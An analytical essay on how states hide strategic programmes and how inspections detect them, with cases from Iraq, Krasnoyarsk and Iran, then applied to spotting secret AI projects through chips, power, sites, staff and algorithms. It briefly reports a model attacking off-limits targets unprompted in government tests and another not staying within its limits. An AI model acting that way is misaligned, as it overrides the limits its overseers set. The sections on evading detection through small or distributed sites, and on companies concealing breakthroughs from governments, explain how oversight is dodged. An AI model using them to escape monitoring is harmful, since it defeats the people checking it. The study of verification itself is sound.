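The ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to check Iraq's compliance alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

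Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon and had hidden its progress from American intelligence. Its first declarations after the war left out this work and falsely denied that it had a biological weapons programme. In June 1991, inspectors photographed lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. That summer Iraq also destroyed many weapons in secret and without proper records, which made it much harder to prove later that they no longer existed.

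The biological programme stayed hidden for longer. Inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and they forced a partial admission in July 1995. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month after a family dispute, and only then, four years after inspections began, did Iraq admit that it had put biological agents into weapons. Coe and Vaynman write that most of the programme came to light only when he defected, which slightly understates what the inspectors had achieved.

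By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, favour the explanation that Saddam feared for his life. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. The Central Intelligence Agency had placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with plotters.

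At some sites the problem was almost impossible to solve. Saddam's palaces were big enough to contain weapons work, but he lived in them, and an inspection could reveal how his guards protected him. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his protection. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

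Most senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. How strongly a refusal indicates guilt depends on how often an innocent government would refuse. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% belief that a country has a hidden programme, and thinks a guilty government would refuse an inspection nine times in ten. If an innocent one would refuse only once in ten, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to 90%. If fear of a coup would make an innocent government refuse seven times in ten, the probability rises only to about 56%. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting himself, but few senior officials appreciated how strong this motive was.

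Searches that found nothing were not very reassuring either. In 2002 American intelligence agencies still concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was pursuing banned weapons. Iraq had hidden things so well in the past that the agencies did not expect to find direct evidence.

After the war, investigators put more weight on the possibility that Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman consider this a mistake, but the two explanations are compatible, since a ruler could fear both a coup and an invasion.

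It is also unclear whether any inspection could have settled the matter. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that inspectors could not prove a negative. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, did establish that the programmes had ended, and at modest cost. But the regime had fallen by then, so the group could question former officials and read the regime's papers. UN inspectors working under Saddam would have found the task much harder.

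Saddam had little to gain from complying. American officials had said publicly that sanctions should stay while he remained in power, so they had little to withdraw if they caught him cheating. The United States also wanted Saddam gone, so Coe and Vaynman go too far when they claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided without the conflict between transparency and security.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back until November 2002. The United States invaded four months later and found no stockpiles. Iraq had lied about its weapons for the first few years of the inspection regime. After that, it told the truth about them but could not safely prove it, and from outside its behavior looked much the same as before.

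### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. A state with a good enough defence might strike first and expect to survive retaliation. Such a defence needs very large radars, which take years to build, so the treaty restricted these too, to stop either side from preparing a sudden breakout. New early-warning radars had to be built at the edge of the country and face outwards.

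In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

Nobody could deny that the radar existed, so the two sides argued about its purpose. Some American officials feared that it was part of a secret national missile defence. Former Soviet officials later said it was meant to close a gap in the Soviet warning system, through which missiles from American submarines in the Pacific could approach. A legal site in the far north-east would have meant building on frozen ground, a long way from roads and power, so the planners chose somewhere cheaper. Members of the US Congress who visited in 1987 found an unfinished building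 that looked poorly suited to directing a missile defence.

The Soviet Union stopped construction soon after that visit. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a clear violation, and the government agreed to tear it down. Nine months later, he was still denying the biological programme. The political climate was no worse in 1990 and he served the same president, but the evidence was different. The Americans had photographs of the radar, while their evidence on biological weapons came mainly from a defector whose account Soviet officials still hoped to discredit.

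The United States responded slowly, with protests, public accusations and a refusal to conclude a new agreement on nuclear weapons while the radar stood. Six years passed before Moscow admitted the breach. The response was still fast enough because the radar was also slow to build. Work had started around 1980 and the satellites exposed it about three years later, but the radar never came into operation.

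The Krasnoyarsk case gives some reason to expect that other states will detect anything large that takes a long time to build. It is a weaker guide to how a state would behave near a breakthrough, because the radar would not have given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, and the planners broke the treaty mainly to save money.

### Iran before and after the attacks

Iran, like Iraq in the 1980s, was under routine inspection while it moved towards the threshold of a nuclear weapon. It belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check that none of it goes into bombs. In 2015 Iran accepted tighter limits and closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left that deal in 2018. After a leading Iranian nuclear scientist was killed in November 2020, Iran's parliament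 ordered more enrichment and an end to the extra monitoring. From 2021 inspectors could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making. That year, Iran also began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% used in bombs.

Iran therefore became less open as its capability grew, as one would expect if states hide more as they approach a breakthrough. But Iran was also retaliating for sanctions and sabotage, and it let inspectors keep measuring its 60% enriched uranium, which a government preparing to build a bomb quickly and in secret would have had most reason to hide. By showing the uranium, Iran could put pressure on Washington, much as a state in Green and Long's account reveals a capability to win concessions.

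On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because Iran had not fully cooperated over undeclared material at several sites. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to go there on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel attacked that day.

The United States joined the strikes on 22 June, attacking three sites, and the strikes ended on 24 June. AP's *Iran’s nuclear ambassador alleges that US-Israeli airstrikes targeted the Natanz enrichment facility* (2026) reports that Israel left the above-ground plant at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, "functionally destroyed" and damaged the underground halls, which American bunker-busting bombs then hit again. According to an IAEA report (2026), the agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors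 for safety reasons.

Before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Since then, no outsider has been able to verify where it is or how much is left.

Inspections partly recovered and then collapsed again. The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it said was the text of an IAEA report with this chronology:

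- On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.
- On 9 September Iran's foreign minister and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume.
- On 20 November the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

Just before the Cairo agreement ended, Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. Since then inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

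Each side has a legal argument. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the board that safe access to the attacked sites was "materially impossible". He pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors because of the danger, and he cited treaty law that excuses a state from duties that events have made impossible to perform. In a paper circulated in June, Iran (2026) added that there was no standard procedure for inspecting nuclear facilities after an attack. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, replied that a state can never suspend these inspections. It noted that the IAEA saw no current technical or safety reason to stay away.

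The two sides were no closer to agreement in November. Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections required an end to attacks and credible guarantees against new ones (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Grossi proposed gradual steps to bring the inspectors back. ANI reported on 30 November that Iran was still refusing (*Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

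### Did inspections give Iran's attackers their targets?

Iran has accused the IAEA of helping its enemies. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, relays a claim that leaks from the IAEA had earlier helped saboteurs. According to Iran International, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi called the idea that the agency's data had enabled the attacks on Iran an "absurd narrative" and said the IAEA does not share confidential inspection findings.

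The public evidence does not show that the attackers needed secret inspection data. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, before inspectors had visited it. Western intelligence agencies knew of Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain, before Iran declared it in 2009. In June 2025 Israel killed nuclear scientists and military commanders, whom no inspector had been tracking, so it clearly had excellent sources of its own.

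Keeping a facility undeclared does not guarantee its safety either. Israel bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq in 1981 and an undeclared one in Syria in 2007.

Inspections may have contributed to the attacks less directly. The IAEA had published how much 60% enriched uranium Iran had, and its board declared Iran in breach the day before Israel struck. Israel had been planning the operation for months, so the board's decision did not cause it. But the reports gave the attackers a public justification, which an accurate report can do even if it contains nothing secret. A government with an unusually capable AI system might likewise worry that rivals could use its honest declaration to argue for a strike on data centres they had already found.

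Iran's fear of providing targets is better founded now than before the attacks. If Iran told inspectors where its enriched uranium was, and the information leaked, Israel or the United States could bomb it. Najafi asked in November whether inspection data could help new strikes, and noted reports that the United States was offering rewards for information about the programme and its scientists. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* reports that he said Iran would consider each inspection request separately. He has an obvious interest in raising this concern, since it would also suit a government that had moved the uranium to build a bomb.

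The IAEA has not learned the exact location of Iran's Isfahan plant, and outsiders do not know whether it contains nuclear material. If the plant survived the attacks, Iran has a strong reason to keep its location secret, whatever it plans to do there. The agency says it cannot rule out that material has gone missing. Libnanews notes that this is a failure of verification, not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

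Iran is weak evidence that states suffer for being open, because it had restricted monitoring for four years and left questions about undeclared material unanswered. Full transparency might have given its enemies less reason to attack. The case is much clearer evidence that an attack reduces transparency. Seventeen months after the first strikes, governments knew far less about Iran's uranium than they had the day before the strikes began.

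### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the state hid | Main motive | Who found out | How late | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | The project and its methods | To keep a military lead | Soviet spies, and Flyorov from journals | Very early, nearly four years before the first test | A Soviet bomb in 1949 and no joint control |
| Iraq to 1995 | Nuclear and biological programmes | To keep the weapons or the ability to make them | Inspectors and a defector | Up to four years after inspections began | Continued sanctions and deep distrust |
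| Iraq from 1996 | Mainly the regime's own security | Fear of a coup | Investigators after the invasion | About seven years | A war over weapons that no longer existed |
| Krasnoyarsk | The radar's purpose | To save money and time | Satellites | About three years, before the radar worked | Admission and demolition |
| Iran since June 2025 | The state and location of its enriched uranium | Fear of attack, bargaining, or a wish to keep a route to the bomb | Nobody in public | Still unknown | Referral to the Security Council and a continuing standoff |

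The United States, when it was building the atomic bomb, is the clearest example of a state that knew it was close to a decisive capability. It chose secrecy, but it had no agreement to break. Iraq came close to a bomb before the Gulf War and hid the work from routine inspectors, but the concealment had begun in the early 1980s, when a bomb was still far off. The other motives in the table were more ordinary, and several would exist without any breakthrough. A monitor who assumed that a secretive state must be racing would have been right about Iraq in 1991 but wrong in 1999.

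Inspectors rarely uncovered the truth alone. They did best when a spy, a defector or a photograph showed them where to look, and when the state could not move or disguise what they were looking for. Discovery did not reliably lead to a good response. The Soviets could not act on what they knew about the bomb, and the Americans waited six years for an admission about Krasnoyarsk and went to war in Iraq on a mistaken belief.

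### The cases that nobody knows about

These cases make concealment look harder than it is, because the historical record includes only secret programmes that somebody eventually exposed or admitted to, and none that governments hid successfully.

It also makes exposure look faster than it is. Imagine 100 secret programmes that start in the same year, each with a 5% chance of exposure in any year. On average, a programme stays hidden for 20 years. But after 20 years, about 36 will still be secret, and the 64 that a historian knows of will have stayed hidden for less than nine years on average. The Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes may likewise be among the easier cases to find.

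Governments sometimes reveal a secret after it has stopped mattering. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, but did not admit it had built them until 1993. Other countries had long suspected a weapons programme, but they learned the details because the president chose to announce them. Without his announcement, the programme might still be unconfirmed.

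False suspicions are probably missing from the record too. The world knows the United States was wrong about Iraq because an army occupied the country and investigators searched it. When a suspected state is innocent and nobody invades, the suspicion may last for decades or fade, and it is never recorded as a mistake. Historians therefore have a poor idea of how often innocent states are suspected.

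Successful restraint attracts much less attention than cheating, and a government that considers breaking an agreement but decides against it may leave little public record. One better-documented success is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets had long resisted inspections on security grounds. But according to Coe and Vaynman, their political leaders decided that the military was mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass it without much affecting the balance of power. The Americans dropped their demand to inspect any site at any time after realising that they could not accept such inspections themselves.

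The record is missing cases of successful concealment, which makes secrecy look less effective than it is. It is also missing cases of restraint, which makes cheating look more common than it is. These gaps bias the record in opposite directions and nobody knows which is larger, so we can't use the record to calculate how often a state under a transparency regime would cheat.

Coe and Vaynman try to compensate for their small number of cases by pointing out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the cases were important, but most of the money came from a few very large rivalries, and an arms race on which two superpowers spend a trillion dollars is still only one example of how states behave. A fairer test would list all monitored agreements, including the uneventful ones, and count how many members cheated, how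 many were wrongly suspected, and how many kept their word.

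## Which parts of an AI breakthrough could be hidden, and for how long?

A government that suspects a secret AI project has to judge it from outside while the work is going on. The project will leave detectable signs at different stages, but most of them indicate its size rather than what it has achieved.

| Signature | When it appears | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
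| Chips | Months or years before a large training run | The largest run the owner could attempt | What the owner will use them for |
| Buildings | During construction | Location and rough size | Who uses the chips inside, and for what |
| Power | A grid connection before the run, then steady demand during it | How much computing is going on | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
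| Network traffic | Only while the chips are working | Whether many chips share one task | What the task is and how well it is going |
| Staff | From the first idea onwards | The purpose, and sometimes the progress | Whether the source is well placed and truthful |
| Publications | After a result, or when they stop | Methods and lines of research | Whatever the laboratory withholds |
| Deployed products | Last | The least that the laboratory can do | Any better system it keeps to itself |

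Suppose a government orders chips in month 0, starts building in month 3, switches the chips on in month 15 and completes the breakthrough in month 20. A rival that spots the building site as soon as work starts gets 17 months of warning. If it notices only the electricity demand, it gets five months, and if it notices nothing until a product appears, it gets none. These dates are invented, but they show how much a rival's warning time depends on which sign it can detect.

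### Chips, power and buildings

Chips are the best early signature because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and three firms supply the processors' fast memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

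Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Governments could locate many more if they cooperated. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a proposed deal in which the United States and China would search customer records together. The AI Futures Project, which designed the deal, estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. But 1.5% of today's stock would still be about 300,000 chips.

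In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, need about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly as much power as 120,000 American homes use. They also cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten give a range of 335 to 1,325, but both figures come from the same 2023 research, so they don't reflect growth since then, and they probably miss many Chinese sites. The chip count is a better guide to the present. If the average chip uses about as much power as an H100, 20.2 million chips need about 26,000 MW, enough for about 200 sites of 130 MW.

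How well an observer can pick out a site depends heavily on its size:

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A very large industrial site | No good estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
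| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000–30,000 |

There is little evidence for the 10 MW line. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a government that tried hard might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

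Finding a data centre in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch admits that it may miss obscure sites below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and that its estimates of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two. If analysts searched a million buildings with a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would also have 1,000 false alarms to rule out. Even a real data centre may not be used for AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 MW, and in 2024 AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use.

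Other records can narrow the search. Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that suppliers' documents could expose a hidden site, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. They also suggest checking whether the declared use of computing is plausible. For example, a leading AI company's claim that it used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations would warrant further investigation.

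All of these methods become less effective over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year, and that chips do about 60% more work per watt each year. At those rates, a capability that needed 130 MW would need about 27 MW a year later and less than 6 MW after two years. But rivals would be using the same improvements to build better models in their largest data centres. A small hidden project could therefore match an old frontier model much more easily than overtake the newest one, unless it had a better idea than everybody else.

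### Traffic, staff and publications

Network traffic can help show what chips are doing. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic that monitors could tell such tasks apart by measuring power use and communication, at least if inspectors had temporary access to the code. A foreign intelligence agency without that access might notice heavy traffic between two sites, but it usually couldn't see traffic within a single site.

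People who work on a project can reveal its purpose, which satellites cannot. They are also involved from the beginning, so an informant could give a rival more warning than the sight of a building would. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that small sites employ fewer people and attract less public attention, so a small project is harder to detect through its people as well as through its physical signs.

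According to AI Frontiers, American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, partly because the Chinese state has more freedom to watch its own citizens. But China reveals more voluntarily, since its leading companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to download. If a Chinese company suddenly stopped publishing, that would attract attention, much as the missing fission papers attracted Flyorov's, though the company might just have decided to charge for its models.

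### Could training across many sites stay secret?

Developers usually train a large model in one data centre or a few, because the chips have to communicate so much. Researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, so the chips can be much further apart. Scher and Thiergart consider a project of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would need about 6 MW, and they think a state could probably hide sites that small. A determined government could afford the project even if dividing it raised the cost by 30%. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding data centres.

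In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI is much more confident that such a project would be discovered. The paper examines a proposed agreement that would require states to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Under the proposal's original wording, a cheater could feasibly train a model across many small unregistered clusters. MIRI has since added a limit on memory, which it expects would nearly double the cheater's costs and require five times as many clusters. The cheater would need tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI thinks it "highly unlikely" that this could stay secret.

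This argument depends mostly on how many people are involved. Suppose that each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so within a year is above 99% if 5,000 people know enough to report it, and about 18% if only 200 do. A harsh government could lower these odds, but only by frightening or deceiving many people.

The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions. Scher reviewed MIRI's later work. MIRI assumes that governments have already located nearly all chips and registered every cluster above its limit, so a cheater has to use chips that governments have not located, in very small groups. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the cheater has whole buildings full of chips, which is closer to Daley's reference case, which covers only large runs and large clusters. MIRI's figures also come from a simulation that extends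 the results of small experiments to a scale nobody has tried, and MIRI had not yet published the full study when it announced them.

### When the breakthrough is an idea

Researchers can test a better algorithm on chips that the laboratory has already declared, so a monitor would see the same site using the same amount of power. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a discovery that made training ten times as efficient would be worth about two years of ordinary progress, yet the site's power use would not reveal it.

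AI Frontiers cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and AI developers in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and it credited better algorithms for part of its success. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that intelligence agencies track new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient uses of data, as well as chips and data centres. The example is worrying because DeepSeek announced R1 itself and publishes its work, and outsiders are likely to be worse at spotting advances that a company conceals.

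Daley's other route to new capabilities, giving a finished model more compute, may be just as hard to notice. A company with millions of customers already owns the chips for this. If it moved half of them from serving customers to doing AI research, the site's power use might barely change. Even monitors who could distinguish training a model from running a finished one might not know whether the model was answering customers or improving its successor. Customers might notice slower service, but companies can run short of chips for many ordinary reasons.

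Testing a secret idea would leave some traces. Researchers usually have to run larger and larger experiments before they can trust a promising idea, and a monitor with access to the site's records might notice an unusual series of them. The people who had the idea could also report it. But if there were 20 of them, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a year, the chance of exposure that year would be only about 2%. The secret could easily last until a researcher changed jobs or the laboratory used the new system openly.

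Plan A is meant to allow for this. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a defender of the plan points out that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute does not. Under the plan, permitted progress would therefore come mainly from using more chips, while governments tightly restricted work on algorithms. Progress would then be easier to see, but governments would have to police what researchers discover, which is harder than counting chips. The same discussion mentions a median estimate that a secret project could have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. The plan is set some years ahead, when the world would have many more chips than it does now.

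### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains more generally why states have managed to control some technologies and not others. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so the paper applies two tests. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would see. A technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and which is also deeply integrated, falls into what the paper calls a "dead zone", where inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too many other secrets.

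In the early 1960s, long-range missiles were hard to distinguish from space rockets because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans wanted inspectors at both missile and space launch sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and still stood on open launch pads, while missiles had moved into underground silos. American analysts could tell the two apart in satellite images, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Missiles also had few uses, so neither side had to expose much else.

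Biotechnology moved in the opposite direction. Before the molecular biology discoveries that began in 1953, biological weapons were already hard to distinguish from peaceful research, but the technology had fairly few uses. States could still agree in 1925 to ban the use of these weapons in war, which would be visible on the battlefield. As biotechnology spread through medicine and industry, inspections risked exposing many more secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find in the dead zone, and it has no inspections.

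| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles before 1970 | With difficulty | Little | Failed talks on a freeze |
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Easily | Little | Several treaties |
| Biotechnology before 1953 | With difficulty | Little | A ban on use in war |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | With difficulty | Deeply in the economy | A ban without inspections |
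| AI | With difficulty | Increasingly, in both realms | No binding treaty between the leading powers |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fail both tests. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and states will not want to show that code to a rival, because similar code may run many of their other weapons and commercial products. They suggest that states agree on how to behave with AI rather than limit what each can build. They accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done, which is little help against a decisive capability.

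Their forecast deserves to be taken seriously, but it is uncertain. They examined 24 technologies, only five of which were ever in the dead zone, and they scored the technologies themselves. The missile case also shows that a technology can become easier to control without better satellites, because states change how they use it.

A regime like Daley's would also avoid part of the problem because it would apply to every large training run. Inspectors would have to establish how big a run was, but not whether its purpose was military. Integration would remain a serious obstacle, since the same data centre might serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres on sensitive military sites.

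### Can rivals see enough to deter each other?

Poor visibility is a particular problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory that states will sabotage a rival's project before it can succeed. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, which may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. He adds that the work is spread across many organisations, including at least a dozen laboratories in the United States, and that the spying needed to track it could itself provoke a crisis.

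A state could therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Arnold thinks that fear of the first mistake will make the second more likely. Suppose a government believes that missing a breakthrough would be 20 times as bad as sabotaging an innocent project. To minimise its expected losses, it would attack once it put the chance of a real breakthrough above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If it considered a miss only four times as bad, it would wait until it put the chance at 20%. Each side can also guess that the other is reasoning this way, which gives both a reason to strike first.

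Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had already accepted that states would need better ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They suggested AI might help verify compliance once development no longer needed such large sites. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive after the dangerous moment. Hendrycks and Khoja better answer his point about speed. If the last stage takes months or years, as they expect, a rival that misses the first signs will have other chances to notice.

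A rough measure of progress may also be enough for a rival. Thousands of AI systems doing research together would need a great many chips, probably in large data centres that satellites had already found. But from outside, such a project could look like a company serving its customers. To tell the difference, a rival would need a spy in the laboratory or access to its computers.

Deterrence would then rest mostly on espionage. If Arnold is right that China can see into American laboratories more easily than the United States can see into Chinese ones, Beijing would have a better idea than Washington of when to act.

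### What companies had not released in 2026

By 2026 the model a laboratory sold, the most obvious evidence of what it could do, was often not its best. In October OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts produced by a model that it had not made public. In September the company had claimed progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, based on the same model's work. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, though OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

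Mathematicians could judge these results without seeing the model. A rival government could learn from the results that OpenAI had a system well ahead of its public ones, at least in mathematics. But a proof does not reveal how much compute the model used, when its training finished or how well it could attack a computer network. OpenAI also chose the date and subject of the announcement. If it had said nothing, comparisons of public models would have shown no sign of the system.

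Outsiders learned of another unreleased model through the press. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. The decision was cautious, but it meant the public still saw an older model while OpenAI had a newer one.

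Even a released model can be more capable inside the laboratory than it appears to customers. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests to attack computer systems, so a rival that tested only that version would underestimate the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examined an earlier version with these safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked off-limits targets without being asked to carry out an attack.

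Delays in release can also hide a lead. If two countries release equally good models at the same time, but one finished its model a month earlier and the other seven months earlier, the second country is really six months ahead. No treaty obliges these companies to tell a foreign government about unreleased models, so none of this violated a treaty, but it shows that a laboratory can keep an important advance hidden for weeks or months in the normal course of business.

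### When a company hides from its own government

A company may have reasons to hide a breakthrough that have nothing to do with foreign rivals. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company might fear that public panic would lead the government to slow it down or shut it down. It might also fear that the government would nationalise it and take control of its model, particularly if somebody could use the model to seize power from the government.

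A government can uncover such a secret by demanding the company's records, questioning its staff, getting its electricity bills from the utility or sending inspectors into the building. Employees who report the company may also have legal protection. These powers are of little use if nobody in government thinks to use them, and officials may not understand what they find. But a company would struggle to hide a large project from a government determined to look.

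A foreign rival has none of these powers, and a state hiding a project can use them against it. The state can classify the research, keep foreign aircraft away, withhold the utility's records and treat an informant as a traitor. The rival can still use satellites, which need nobody's permission, and spies. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, satellites work best on the largest sites, so they would be least useful against a state with a new algorithm and an ordinary data centre.

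The two kinds of secret can also combine. If an American company hid a breakthrough from Washington, Washington might declare in good faith that no such breakthrough existed. If Beijing then learned of the project from its spies, it would have little reason to believe that Washington had not known. A Chinese company may be less likely to keep such a secret from Beijing, because the leading Chinese companies have closer ties to their government and a legal duty to assist it.

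## How could monitoring give warning before the breakthrough is complete?

Monitoring gives useful warning only if a government can detect a rival's secret AI project, confirm what it has found and respond before the breakout is complete. Daley points out that if monitors discover a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery gives them information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

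Barnard, Oppenheimer and three other consultants to the US State Department (1946) set much the same test for atomic weapons. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, called for reliable danger signals that would "flash early enough" for other nations to act.

### How nuclear inspectors use time

The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into weapon parts, and uses that estimate to set itself a deadline for noticing that a bomb's worth is missing. The deadline is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Even these deadlines can be too slow, because a state that already has plutonium metal might need only seven to ten days to shape it for a weapon.

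Breakout time, a related measure used in negotiating the 2015 Iran deal, was the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped respecting any limits. Before the deal, American officials estimated this at two to three months, and the deal's limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks were meant to extend it to a year. By 2023, the deal had broken down and Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, and a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days. The deal had increased warning time in two ways, by letting inspectors see more and by keeping Iran further from a bomb.

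For AI, the nearest equivalent is the time a state would need to train a decisive system with the chips it has:

training time = compute needed ÷ (number of chips × useful work per chip)

Suppose that a decisive system needs 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and that an H100 chip does about 400 trillion useful FLOP a second. A state with 100,000 of these chips would need about 145 days. If its researchers found a method that needed only a third of the compute, the state would need about 48 days.

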